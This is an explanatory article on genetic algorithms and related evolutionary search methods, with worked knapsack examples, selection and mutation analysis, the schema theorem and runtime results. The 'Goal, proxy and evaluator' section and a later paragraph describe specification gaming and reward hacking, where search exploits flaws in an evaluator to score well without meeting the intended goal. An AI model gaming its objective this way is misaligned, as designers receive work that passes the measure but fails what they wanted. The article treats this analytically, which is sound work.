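# Genetic algorithms: how evolutionary search finds solutions, and how it exploits flawed objectives

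## What is a genetic algorithm, and what does it optimise?

A genetic algorithm is a computer procedure that searches for good solutions to a problem by a process modelled on breeding. It starts with a *population* of proposed solutions, called *candidates*, which are usually random. A rule called the *fitness function* gives each candidate a numerical score. The algorithm then makes a new population from altered copies of the candidates that scored well, scores those, and repeats. Each round is a *generation*. Over many generations the scores in the population tend to rise, even though the programmer has written no instructions for building a good solution.

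Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, lists four elements that most genetic algorithms share: a population, selection according to fitness, crossover and mutation. Selection picks the candidates that become parents, and fitter candidates are more likely to be chosen. The strength of this preference is called *selection pressure*. Crossover combines parts of two parents and mutation makes small random changes; both are forms of *variation*. A run typically lasts from 50 to 500 generations or more. Two runs on the same problem usually differ in detail because chance plays a large part.

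The word "fitness" comes from biology, where population geneticists use it to mean an organism's expected number of offspring. Altenberg (2016), in *Evolutionary Computation*, notes that researchers in that field use it as shorthand for the score. A candidate leaves many offspring because a rule has given it a high score, whereas a wild horse counts as fit because it leaves many foals. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) makes a better comparison, with a stud farm, where the breeder decides which trait matters, mates the fastest horses and hopes for faster ones.

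### Genotype and phenotype

A genetic algorithm varies the encoded description of a candidate, called the *genotype*, and scores the object or behaviour that results from it, called the *phenotype*. These terms also come from biology.

In Mitchell's example, a robot has to travel from an entrance to an exit in no more than 100 moves. Each move is encoded in two bits, with 00 for backward, 01 for left, 10 for forward and 11 for right, so a plan of 100 moves takes 200 bits. A string that starts 10 10 01 10 11 00 10 sends the robot forward, forward, left, forward, right, backward and forward. The string is the genotype, and the robot's route is the phenotype. To score a candidate, a program runs the whole string and counts the steps between the robot's final position and the exit. Fewer steps mean higher fitness.

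There are 2^200 such strings, about 1.6 × 10^60, which is too many to try them all. Small changes to a string can also have large effects. If a mutation flips the second bit, the robot's first move becomes "right" instead of "forward", which shifts every later position on the route.

Designers have to choose how to decode one level into the other. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, warn that a complicated decoding can make a problem harder, and they think most practitioners prefer a representation close to the real object. But almost any representation can work. Robert Axelrod, who studied the Prisoner's Dilemma (a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect), encoded strategies for repeated play in 70 bits. Sixty-four bits set the response to each possible history of the last three rounds, and the other six supply an imaginary history for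 the opening rounds. Crossover and mutation treat those 70 bits just as they treat the robot's 200. The bits get their meaning only from the decoding and the scoring, both of which the designer supplies.

### When designers use it

A genetic algorithm suits problems whose solutions are easy to score but hard to derive. John Holland, who invented the method, gives sorting as a simple example in *Genetic Algorithms*. Writing a program that puts numbers in ascending order takes more thought than checking its output, which only requires comparing each entry with the one before it.

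Genetic algorithms are also commonly used when no gradient is available. A gradient shows, for each adjustable number in a design, whether a small increase would raise or lower the score, and many optimisation methods depend on having one. It can be computed when the score is a formula made of smooth functions. But a score that comes from running a simulation or driving a robot across a room often has no usable formula, and it may be noisy or change abruptly. A genetic algorithm can still be used in these cases because it requires only the score itself.

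Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer (2021), in *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms*, add a second contrast. A gradient method moves a single solution in the direction of greatest improvement, while a genetic algorithm keeps a population of solutions spread over the possibilities. This matters in a textbook problem from Mitchell, which is to find the x between 0 and π that maximises x + |sin(32x)|. The curve has 32 peaks, each a little higher than the one before, and a method that only climbs from its starting point will stop at the nearest peak. Vié and colleagues recommend genetic algorithms especially where designers know little about the structure of the problem.

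Engineers traditionally replace a messy problem with a simplified mathematical model that standard methods can solve. Bäck and colleagues argue that the model may be so simple that its solution does not solve the original problem. With an evolutionary search, the engineer can keep a detailed simulation and use it to score candidates. This is a real advantage, though a simulation is also a simplified model.

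A genetic algorithm with a population of 100 requires 50,000 scorings over 500 generations, and Vié and colleagues list this heavy computation among the method's main drawbacks. Scoring therefore has to be automatic and reasonably fast, which gives designers a reason to settle for simple measures even when they could think of better ones.

### History

Several people tried evolution on early computers. Altenberg names Nils Aall Barricelli in the early 1950s, George Box and Alex Fraser later in that decade, and Hans Bremermann in the early 1960s. Holland, who taught at the University of Michigan, said the first attempts fared poorly because they relied on mutation and neglected mating. He had become convinced that recombining groups of genes was a critical part of evolution, and by the mid-1960s he had a technique that used both mutation and mating. His book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial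 Systems* followed in 1975. According to *Adaptive Computation*, a retrospective on his career, Holland wanted a general theory of adaptation that would inform biology as much as computer science, and the later success in optimisation was a welcome extra. Optimisation has nonetheless become by far the largest use of genetic algorithms.

Other researchers arrived at similar methods independently. Lawrence Fogel proposed evolutionary programming in 1964 as a route to artificial intelligence, and at about the same time Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies for difficult engineering problems. John Koza established genetic programming in 1990 as an offshoot of Holland's line of work. In their original forms, genetic algorithms evolve strings of bits, evolution strategies evolve lists of real numbers, evolutionary programming evolves finite-state machines (simple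 devices that turn sequences of input symbols into sequences of outputs), and genetic programming evolves computer programs. The groups worked largely in isolation until the early 1990s and merged into one field by the mid-1990s. By 1997 they had borrowed so much from one another that Bäck and colleagues thought the separate labels could mislead. A genetic algorithm is one kind of *evolutionary algorithm*, the general term for any search that repeatedly varies candidates and selects among them by score.

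### Goal, proxy and evaluator

The *intended goal* is what the designer wants from the search, whether or not the fitness function captures it. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for that goal. Designers use proxies because the outcomes people want are often difficult to measure directly (*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

In a few cases, the fitness function matches the goal exactly. Someone who wants the largest value of x + |sin(32x)| can use that value as the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a theoretical paper on the limits of optimisation, treats the stated objective of a learning system as at best a proxy for the true one, and in practice the same is true of the fitness function for any real task.

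Even Holland's sorting test is an imperfect proxy for its goal, a program that puts any list of numbers in ascending order. The test is whether each entry in the output is larger than the one before. A program that ignores its input and always prints 1, 2, 3 passes. A correct program that receives 4, 7 and 4 prints 4, 4, 7 and fails, because the second 4 is not larger than the first. A designer can fix these problems only after noticing them, by allowing ties and requiring the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

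The *evaluator* is everything that produces the score: the fitness function and the simulator, hardware, test suite or model it relies on. Suppose a designer wants a stable gait for a legged robot. Lehman and colleagues suggest an intuitive fitness function, the distance the robot walks before it falls. If the robot exists only in simulation, the evaluator includes the simulated physics, the code that records the robot's position and the code that determines what counts as a fall.

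Errors can enter in two places. The proxy, distance, can diverge from the goal, stability, so a gait could cover a lot of ground in a way that the designer would reject on sight. The simulator can also misjudge how far a gait would travel on a real floor, so a gait could score well only because the simulated physics is wrong. Lehman and colleagues, who collected first-hand accounts of surprising results from researchers in the field, make much the same distinction, putting misspecified fitness functions in one category and previously unknown bugs in another.

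A genetic algorithm cannot correct either error, because its only access to the goal is through the score. In Mitchell's description of the procedure, each candidate x receives a score F(x), and a higher score makes it more likely to become a parent. Selection uses nothing else. If two designers both score candidates by distance walked before a fall, in the same simulator and with the same random numbers, their runs will be identical, even if one wants a robot that can carry fragile loads and the other wants to win a race.

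A genetic algorithm optimises the evaluator's output, F(x). Let G(x) be how well a candidate meets the intended goal. The search pushes the population towards candidates with a high F(x), but a candidate that maximises F need not maximise G. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a positive correlation between a proxy and its target in some reference set does not establish that maximising the proxy will maximise the target. The random candidates at the start of a run are one such reference set. Among random gaits, those that travel farther may well be steadier, but selection moves the population away from random gaits, and the correlation may not hold among the gaits it produces.

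In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the stated objective without achieving the intended goal. They use "specification" broadly, to include the environment in which a system learns as well as the rule that scores it. An *exploit* is a candidate that scores highly through a flaw in the evaluator but fails the intended goal. When the score is a reward, as in reinforcement learning (which trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions), this is usually called *reward hacking*. Not every surprising candidate is an exploit, since a search that can find loopholes can also find good ideas that its designer missed. Krakovna and colleagues place both on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart.

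*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once someone optimises it. In a genetic algorithm, selection does the optimising. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975 when he remarked that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when someone tries to use it for control, a remark reproduced in *Embedded Agency* (2019). The more familiar version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, is Marilyn Strathern's, according to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). The severity of the effect varies. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

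## How does one run of a genetic algorithm work?

For a population of N candidates, each a string of n bits, a simple genetic algorithm runs as follows.

```
create N random bit strings and score them
repeat until the stopping rule is met:
    copy the best candidate into the new population     (elitism)
    until the new population has N members:
        pick two parents, favouring high scores         (selection)
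        usually, swap parts of the two strings          (crossover)
        flip each bit of each child with chance 1/n     (mutation)
        add the children to the new population
    score the new population; it replaces the old one
return the best candidate found
```

A small packing problem can show each step. A knapsack can hold a total weight of 10, and the goal is to pack the most valuable set of items that fits. The six available items, with their weights and values in parentheses, are A (3, 7), B (4, 8), C (5, 10), D (2, 3), E (6, 13) and F (1, 2).

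### Encoding, first population and scoring

Each bit stands for one item, with 1 for packed and 0 for left out, so 100101 means that A, D and F are packed. A set that weighs more than 10 scores 0, and any other set scores its total value. This score correctly measures the intended goal.

Exactly half of the 64 strings are overweight. All six items together weigh 21, so whenever a set fits, the items left out weigh at least 11 and would not fit. Because every overweight set scores 0, the search cannot favor a set that weighs 11, which nearly fits, over one that weighs 21.

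Vié and colleagues explain that a random start is meant to spread the candidates evenly over the possible solutions, and that most populations have tens or hundreds of members. In a small population, an item may be missing from every candidate at the start. With four random strings, there is about a one in three chance that at least one of the six items appears in none of them. A large population requires more scoring in every generation.

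Suppose the random start produces the four candidates below. The last two columns give each candidate's chance of becoming a parent on a single draw under two common selection rules.

| Candidate | Items | Weight | Score | Fitness-proportional | Tournament of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 010010 | B, E | 10 | 21 | 46% | 44% |
| 001100 | C, D | 7 | 13 | 28% | 31% |
| 100101 | A, D, F | 6 | 12 | 26% | 19% |
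| 111000 | A, B, C | 12 | 0 | 0% | 6% |

### Selecting parents

Fitness-proportional selection gives candidate i, with score f_i, the probability

p_i = f_i / (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_N).

The four scores add up to 46, so 010010 has a 21/46 probability of being picked in each draw. People also call this roulette-wheel selection, because each candidate gets a slice of the wheel in proportion to its score. A candidate can be picked several times and so have several offspring.

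The rule depends on the relative sizes of the scores. If the scorer added 100 points to every candidate's score, the best of the four would have a 27% chance of being drawn and the overweight set 22%, so selection would barely favor the better candidates. If the best candidate scored 2,100 instead of 21, it would win 99% of the draws, and its offspring would fill the next generation.

Tournament selection avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The computer draws k candidates at random, and the best of them becomes a parent. If the draws allow repeats and no scores tie, the candidate ranked i-th from the top wins with probability

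p_i = [(N − i + 1)^k − (N − i)^k] / N^k.

The overweight set can win a tournament of two only if both draws land on it, which is a chance of 1 in 16.

Larger tournaments mean stronger selection pressure. If copies of the best candidate make up a share P of the population, then without crossover or mutation their expected share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − P)^k, where k is the tournament size, because a copy wins every tournament in which at least one is drawn. Starting from one copy in 100, the best candidate takes over nearly the whole population in about nine generations when k is 2, and in about three when k is 10. Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, used equations of this kind to compare how quickly several schemes converge, and checked the results against simulations.

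If selection pressure is too strong, the population becomes uniform before the search has tried much else, and crossover between identical parents produces nothing new. If it is too weak, good candidates spread slowly through the population and the search has little direction.

Chance also removes variety. When many equally good candidates compete for as many parent slots as there are candidates, random draws leave out about 37% of them in a single generation. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) calls this effect selection noise, or genetic drift, and notes that it directly affects how well an algorithm performs.

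### Crossover

Suppose selection picks 100101 and 010010, which happens about one time in four under the fitness-proportional rule. *One-point crossover* cuts both strings at the same random place and swaps the tails. A cut after the third bit turns 100|101 and 010|010 into 100010 and 010101. The child 100010 encodes A and E, with a total weight of 9 and a value of 20. The other child encodes B, D and F, with a total weight of 7 and a value of 13.

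The children depend on where the parents are cut. A cut after the second bit gives the same two children, since both parents have 0 as their third bit. Each of the other three possible cuts produces one child over the weight limit and one worth 10 or less.

*Uniform crossover* picks each bit from one parent or the other by a separate coin toss. It treats all positions alike, whereas one-point crossover usually keeps neighbouring bits together and always separates the first bit from the last. The order in which a designer lists the items therefore matters only for one-point crossover. Uniform crossover could produce 32 different children from these two parents, but none would contain item C, because neither parent has it.

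The crossover rate is the probability that a pair of parents exchanges any parts. In an example from Vié and colleagues it is 0.9, so one pair in ten is copied unchanged and goes on to the mutation step. If the rate is low, useful parts of different candidates rarely come together, but a high rate breaks up most good combinations.

### Mutation

Mutation flips each bit independently with a small probability, usually 1/n, which changes one bit per child on average. For the child 100010, the chance of flipping only the last bit is about 1 in 15. That flip adds item F and gives 100011, with weight 10 and value 22.

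No other set within the weight limit is worth as much. A and E have the highest value per unit of weight, and together they fill 9 of the 10 units and are worth 20. The other items are worth at most 2 per unit, so the last unit can add at most 2.

Without mutation, the search could only rearrange the bits that the first population contained. Too much mutation destroys what selection has preserved. For a 200-bit string such as the robot's route, a mutation rate of 10% would change 20 bits in each child on average.

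Witt (2011), in *Tight Bounds on the Optimization Time of the (1+1) EA*, proved that 1/n is the best rate in a simple setting. In the algorithm he analysed, a single parent has a single mutated child, which replaces the parent if its score is at least as good. The problems are linear functions, in which each bit contributes a fixed amount to the score regardless of the others. With a mutation rate of c/n, the expected number of scorings before the algorithm finds the optimum is approximately

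(e^c / c) · n ln n.

The factor e^c/c is smallest at c = 1, the standard rate. Doubling that rate makes the search about 36% longer and halving it about 21% longer, so moderate errors slow it only a little. At five times the standard rate, the search takes about eleven times as long. If the rate grows faster than (ln n)/n as problems get larger, the expected time grows faster than any polynomial in n.

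The knapsack problem is nonlinear because the capacity limit makes the value of one item depend on the others. For example, no single flip improves the candidate 010010, worth 21, because adding any item makes it overweight and removing either one lowers its value. Only the optimum is better, and reaching it takes three simultaneous flips, which drop B and add A and F. At a mutation rate of 1/6, this happens about once in 373 attempts, and at 2/6 about once in 91.

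*Improved Runtime Results for Simple Randomised Search Heuristics on Linear Functions* (2020) reports a similar pattern in experiments that limited how many bits could be 1. A mutation rate of 2/n was fastest, 3/n came next and the standard 1/n was slowest. Once a candidate reaches the limit, it can improve only by turning one bit off and another on, which takes two flips.

*Tight Runtime Bounds for Static Unary Unbiased Evolutionary Algorithms on Linear Functions* (2023) cites a result that the best mutation rate is k/n when a search must flip exactly k bits of an n-bit string at once. For the three flips in the knapsack example, that would be 3/6. At this rate, each bit of the child is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the parent's bit was. The search is then random guessing, which is good enough for the knapsack's 64 strings but impractical for the robot's 2^200.

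### Replacement and stopping

The pseudocode replaces the whole population at once, while a *steady-state* algorithm replaces one or a few candidates at a time. Either way, the best candidate can be lost by chance. If 010010 is paired with 100101, an unchanged copy of 010010 enters the new population only if the pair skips crossover and no bit of the copy flips, which has a probability of about 3%.

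*Elitism* prevents this loss by copying the best candidate, or the best few, into the next generation unchanged. Keeping too many makes the population uniform and leaves less room for new candidates. When scores are noisy, elitism can also preserve a mediocre candidate for many generations because of one lucky score.

In the knapsack problem, a short argument shows that 22 is the maximum, so the run can stop when it reaches that value. Usually the designer has no such proof. Vié and colleagues write that most runs last for a fixed number of generations, and other common rules stop the run at a target score or after a long stretch without improvement. Stopping too early can miss better solutions, while a long run may spend most of its computing time on a population that has stopped changing. The run returns the best candidate it found, which may not be the best possible.

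### Evolution strategies and CMA-ES

Evolution strategies mutate a list of real numbers, such as a robot's joint angles, by adding a random amount to each number, because flipping a bit has no direct equivalent there. The *step size* sets how large these amounts tend to be. No fixed step size suits a whole run. Suppose the best value of some number is 0 and the search has reached 0.01. A typical step of 1 brings only about one child in 125 closer to 0, while a typical step of 0.00001 brings half the children closer, but by almost nothing.

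The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, or CMA-ES, learns suitable steps during the run. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes it as repeated sampling from a normal distribution, which one can picture as a cloud of points around a centre. Each of the λ candidates in a generation comes from

x = m + σ · N(0, C),

where m is the centre of the cloud, σ is the overall step size and the matrix C determines the cloud's shape. If two joint angles have to rise together for the robot to walk well, a suitable C stretches the cloud along that diagonal.

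After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the best ones, often the top half. It then adjusts C according to the rule

C ← (1 − c) · C + c · Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ.

Here y_i is the step from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, and w_i is that candidate's weight. The update makes steps like the recent successful ones more likely. The learning rate c controls how fast the influence of older generations fades. If c is too low, learning is slow, and if it is too high, the matrix degenerates and the search fails. The full algorithm adds a term for the direction in which the centre has moved over several generations.

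Hansen compares this rule, which measures steps from the old centre, with a similar method that measures the spread of the selected candidates around their own average. On a steady slope, Hansen's rule stretches the cloud of candidates in the direction of progress. The other method shrinks the cloud in that direction every generation, so the search can stall partway up the slope.

The algorithm sets σ using a running sum of the centre's recent moves. If the moves point the same way, the sum is longer than random moves would produce. Fewer, larger steps could have covered the same distance, so the algorithm increases σ. If the moves cancel each other out, the search is stepping back and forth, so the algorithm decreases σ.

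CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the scores, so multiplying them all by 100 changes nothing. It also discards every parent, so there is no elitism. Populations can be very small, and Hansen gives nine as an example. He notes that the method can still end at a local optimum, a solution better than everything near it but not the best overall, and that its step-size rule works less well when scores are very noisy.

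### Genetic programming

Genetic programming usually represents programs as trees, and a program can be as simple as a formula. The designer supplies the building blocks, such as x, constants and the operations + and ×. Crossover replaces a randomly chosen branch of one tree with a branch from another, and mutation replaces a branch with a new random one. In some recent systems, a language model writes the changes instead.

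Suppose the aim is to find a formula that gives 1, 3 and 7 when x is 0, 1 and 2. The candidate (x × x) + 3 gives 3, 4 and 7, for a total error of 3. The candidate 5 × (x + 1) gives 5, 10 and 15, for a total of 19. If crossover replaces the 3 in the first candidate with the branch (x + 1) from the second, the child is (x × x) + (x + 1), which fits all three points. A parent with a poor score can still contain a useful part. Fitting three points does not guarantee that the formula is right elsewhere, since many other formulas pass through the same points.

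Unlike the knapsack strings, these candidates can change size. Trees often grow over a run without scoring any better, a problem known as *bloat*, so designers commonly set a maximum size or depth. Crossover can also create formulas that divide by zero, so many systems use a "protected" division that returns a fixed value, typically 1, in that case. An evolved formula can then depend on this rule and give a different answer under ordinary arithmetic.

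### Novelty search

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search keeps the loop but removes the objective from selection. A candidate scores well if it behaves differently from those that came before. The designer chooses how to describe behaviour, and for a robot in a maze the description could be the point where it stops. The novelty of candidate x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours so far:

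ρ(x) = (1/k) · [d(x, 1) + … + d(x, k)].

If k is 3 and a robot stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its three nearest neighbours, its novelty is 3. The neighbours can come from the current population or from an archive of behaviours that were novel when they first appeared. Without an archive, the population could move back and forth between two areas, because each would look new again once the population had left it.

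In novelty search, the designer still needs a test for success, but only to decide when to stop. Selecting for novelty can help when the objective is misleading. For example, if a dead end in the maze lies close to the exit, rewarding robots for being near the exit draws them into the dead end. The designer's description of behaviour now does part of the objective's job of guiding the search. If the maze has no outer wall, robots can keep scoring as novel indefinitely by stopping at new points outside. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, add that novelty search does not work well when the space of possible behaviours is very large.

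### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's algorithm, MAP-Elites, is the best-known form of *quality-diversity search*, which keeps the best candidate of each behavioural type. The designer chooses a score and a few features, then divides each feature's range into intervals to make a grid. For a robot, the score might be speed and the features height and weight. One cell would then hold the fastest tall, light robot and another the fastest short, heavy one.

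The algorithm first places some random candidates in the cells that match their features. It then picks an occupied cell at random, makes a changed copy of the candidate there, and measures the copy's score and features. If the cell that matches the copy's features is empty or holds a lower-scoring candidate, the algorithm puts the copy there. Otherwise it discards the copy. Mouret and Clune, crediting Lehman and Stanley, explain that candidates compete only with similar ones because a single contest for speed would compare bacteria with bears and fail to find the fastest of each.

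In the knapsack problem, the feature could be the number of packed items. A finished map would hold E alone (value 13); B and E (21); A, E and F (22); and A, B, D and F (20). No set of five or six items fits. An ordinary genetic algorithm could easily lose E alone, because it is worth much less than the leading sets. MAP-Elites keeps it in its cell and selects it as a parent as often as any other occupant. This is useful because E alone is two flips from the optimum, while the higher-scoring pair B and E is three flips away.

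Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to detect patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel image. The map's features were a network's connection cost and how far it divided into separate modules. In 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites filled more of the map than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. It also found better single networks, although the ordinary algorithm searched only for the best one. Mouret and Clune called their data preliminary and thought the problem probably favoured diversity, because following the score can lead a search astray on it. Most networks in the final map had parents in nearby cells, but when Mouret and Clune traced the full ancestry of four of them, the ancestors often came from many different regions of the map.

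## Why does evolutionary search find good solutions, and when does it fail?

A run with 50,000 evaluations tests only a tiny fraction of the 2^200 possible routes for Mitchell's robot. It can beat random guessing only if the strings already scored help it find better ones. Holland's schema theorem (1975) was the first well-known account of how this could happen, and for years many researchers treated it as the explanation for why genetic algorithms work.

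### The schema theorem

A *schema* is a template for bit strings in which an asterisk stands for either bit. In the knapsack problem, `****1*` matches every candidate that packs item E, and `*1**1*` matches every candidate that packs B and E. The *order* of a schema H, written o(H), is its number of fixed bits. Its *defining length*, d(H), is the distance between the first and last fixed bits. So `****1*` has order 1 and defining length 0, and `*1**1*` has order 2 and defining length 3.

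The theorem covers a genetic algorithm that uses fitness-proportional selection and one-point crossover and replaces its whole population every generation:

E[m(H, t+1)] ≥ m(H, t) · f(H)/f̄ · [1 − p_c · d(H)/(n − 1)] · (1 − p_m)^o(H).

Here m(H, t) is the number of candidates in generation t that match H, and E[m(H, t+1)] is the expected number in the next generation. The average score of the matching candidates is f(H), and f̄ is the average score of the whole population. The crossover rate is p_c, the chance of flipping each bit is p_m, and n is the length of the string. The ratio f(H)/f̄ gives the effect of selection. The term in square brackets accounts for crossover, which can break up a schema only if the cut falls between its first and last fixed bits. The last factor is the chance that mutation leaves all the fixed bits unchanged.

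The four knapsack candidates from the previous section had an average score of 11.5. Only 010010, which scored 21, packs item E. With a crossover rate of 0.9, a mutation rate of 1/6 and no elitism, the bound for `****1*` is

1 × 21/11.5 × 1 × 5/6 ≈ 1.52,

so the expected number of candidates with item E rises from 1 to at least 1.52. The same candidate is the only match for `*1**1*`, and selection favours it just as much, but the bound is only 0.58 because crossover and mutation break up the longer schema more often. The theorem is an inequality because it ignores new matches. Mutation also adds item E to some children whose parents lacked it, which brings the true expected number for `****1*` to 1.88.

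Short, low-order schemata with above-average scores multiply exponentially only while they are rare and keep their advantage. People usually leave out this condition when they summarise the theorem. As a good schema spreads, it raises the population average, so the ratio f(H)/f̄ falls towards 1. f(H) also depends on which strings are in the population. For example, two of the four candidates include item A, and they scored 12 and 0. Selection therefore cuts the expected number of candidates with item A from two to about one, although the best possible set is A, E and F.

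The *building-block hypothesis*, which goes further than the theorem, is that a genetic algorithm works well when short, low-order schemata with high fitness can recombine into larger schemata with even higher fitness (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*). Holland also argued that the search tests many schemata at once, which he called implicit parallelism. Each 6-bit string matches 64 schemata, so its score provides a little evidence about each of them.

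### Price's equation and the limits of the theorem

The geneticist George Price published a general equation for the effect of selection in 1970. For any measurable trait z, it gives the average in the next generation as

z̄′ = c̄ + Cov(c, w).

Here c is the average value of z among the children of a pair of parents, c̄ is what the average would be if the algorithm chose parents without regard to score, and w is the parents' fitness relative to the population. The covariance is positive if fitter parents tend to have children with more of the trait.

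*The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* (Altenberg, 1995) derives Holland's theorem from this equation by setting z to 1 for candidates that match a schema and 0 for the rest. If z is instead 1 for candidates that score above some threshold, the equation gives the share of the next generation that does so, which is what a designer wants to know. The two choices of z give different covariances, and either can be positive without the other. A schema can therefore spread as the theorem predicts while the search finds no better solutions.

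The clearest case is a needle-in-a-haystack problem, where one string has a high score and all the others have the same low score. Suppose the population already contains the needle. Schemata that match it have above-average scores, so they spread. But the new strings that match them still have the low score, so they do no better than strings picked at random. The schema theorem holds here just as it does on problems where genetic algorithms do well, so it cannot explain why they succeed on some problems and fail on others.

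According to Altenberg's analysis, a search needs a correlation between the fitness of parents and the chance that their children will be exceptionally good. This correlation is strong in OneMax, a standard test problem in which the score is the number of 1s in the string. A mutated child of a 100-bit parent with 70 ones has about a one in seven chance of scoring higher than its parent, while a random string has about a one in 62,000 chance of scoring above 70. The algorithm has this advantage because its way of making children suits the problem. Mutation changes a string slightly, and slightly different strings have similar scores on OneMax.

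The same condition applies to exploits. If a small abuse of a flaw in the evaluator raises the score a little and a larger abuse raises it more, selection can move towards the exploit one step at a time. The search will probably miss an exploit that raises the score only after many simultaneous changes.

Price's equation and the schema theorem both describe change over a single generation. Their terms depend on the current population, so predicting a second generation requires recalculating all of them.

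### The Royal Road experiments

In the early 1990s, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland designed a family of problems with the structure that the building-block hypothesis describes. They called the problems Royal Roads because they expected a genetic algorithm to have an easy route to the best string. The simplest, R1, uses 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all 1s adds 8 points to the string's score, and any other block adds nothing, so the maximum score is 64. Crossover should be able to join completed blocks from different parents.

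The researchers compared a genetic algorithm with three *hill climbers*, which keep one string and change one bit at a time. Steepest-ascent climbing tests every single-bit change and takes the best improvement. Next-ascent climbing takes each improvement as it finds it. Both restart from a new random string when no single-bit change raises the score. Random-mutation climbing flips a randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless it lowers the score.

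Mitchell and colleagues ran the comparison on R1 200 times.

| Method | Average scorings to reach the best string |
|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 61,334 |
| Random-mutation hill climber | 6,179 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climber | never within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climber | never within 256,000 |

Mitchell and Forrest point out in *Fitness Landscapes* that the winning climber, unlike the two that failed, accepts equal scores. If every unfinished block lacks at least two 1s, no single flip can raise the score. The two strict climbers stop there, but the random-mutation climber can drift among strings with equal scores until a block is one flip from completion.

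The genetic algorithm was slow partly because of *hitchhiking*. When one candidate completes a block, its higher score lets its copies spread quickly through the population. The 0s elsewhere in that string spread too, although they add nothing to the score. Soon most candidates have 0s in the same places, so crossover cannot supply the missing 1s. The effect is worst near the completed block, since one-point crossover rarely separates neighbouring bits. Hitchhiking may not be the whole explanation. Howard and Sheppard (2004) note in *The Royal Road Not Taken* that researchers have offered several accounts of the failure.

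A short calculation accounts for the climber's result. It needs about 301 scorings to complete a single block of eight bits. With several blocks, it wastes more and more flips on blocks that are already complete, so the total for eight blocks is about

301.2 × 8 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8) ≈ 6,549,

close to the observed 6,179. Mitchell and colleagues then analysed an idealised genetic algorithm that knows which blocks matter. It draws a fresh random string each time and instantly copies any newly completed block into a saved string. It would need only about 256 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8), or roughly 700 scorings. Nobody could use this procedure on a real problem, because it requires knowing the building blocks in advance. But it shows how much recombination could gain if every new string were an independent sample of every block.

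A real genetic algorithm can come closer to this ideal with a large population, slow selection and enough mutation to keep both bit values present at every position. The designer has to balance these settings against preserving completed blocks. Mitchell and colleagues tried a 128-bit problem called R4, which weakens selection by giving only small rewards for progress. Level 1 requires completing one of its 16 blocks, and levels 2, 3 and 4 require two, four and eight adjacent blocks. In 37 runs, the genetic algorithm and the random-mutation climber took similar times to reach level 1. The genetic algorithm reached levels 2 and 3 much faster, and reached level 3 about twice as often. Neither reached level 4 within a million scorings. Crossover helped on R4, but Mitchell and Forrest concluded that the building-block hypothesis was not enough to identify the problems that suit a genetic algorithm.

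### Runtime analysis

Later theorists turned to *runtime analysis*, in which they choose an algorithm and a problem and prove how many scorings the algorithm needs, on average, to find the best solution. The standard starting point is the one-parent algorithm from the previous section, applied to OneMax.

Suppose k of the n bits are still 0. A mutation improves the string if it flips one of those k bits and leaves the others alone, which has a probability of at least k/(en), where e ≈ 2.718. The expected wait for an improvement is therefore at most en/k scorings. Adding up the waits for k = n, n − 1, …, 1 gives

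en · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) ≈ e · n · ln n.

For n = 100, e·n·ln n is about 1,250, whereas random guessing would take about 10^30 attempts. The last missing 1 takes about 270 scorings, because only one bit in a hundred is still wrong. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, 2018) quotes a more precise formula from earlier work. It subtracts 1.8925n from e·n·ln n and adds some small terms, giving about 1,070 scorings for n = 100. Although the problem is simple, a proof that e is the correct constant in the leading term did not appear until 2010, according to *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021).

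A poor selection rule can make OneMax practically unsolvable. Sudholt (2014), in *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms*, reports proofs that the classic genetic algorithm, with fitness-proportional selection and full replacement of the population, needs exponential time to solve it. The proofs cover populations that are small compared with the string length n, with or without uniform crossover. Candidates in the same generation have similar numbers of 1s, so fitness-proportional selection is only slightly more likely to pick the better candidates, and mutation tends to move strings back towards an even mix of 0s and 1s. For long strings, even reaching 60% 1s takes exponential time.

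Crossover helps when selection is better. Sudholt proved that a genetic algorithm that keeps the best of its parents and children needs at most about (e/2)·n·ln n scorings on OneMax, half as many as any algorithm that uses only standard mutation. This bound leaves out smaller terms and holds only for moderate population sizes. The gain comes from mutations that turn one 0 into a 1 and one 1 into a 0. These mutations leave the score unchanged, so they bring the one-parent algorithm no closer to the optimum. A genetic algorithm can keep both the parent and the child, and uniform crossover then has a one in four chance of taking the 1 at both positions.

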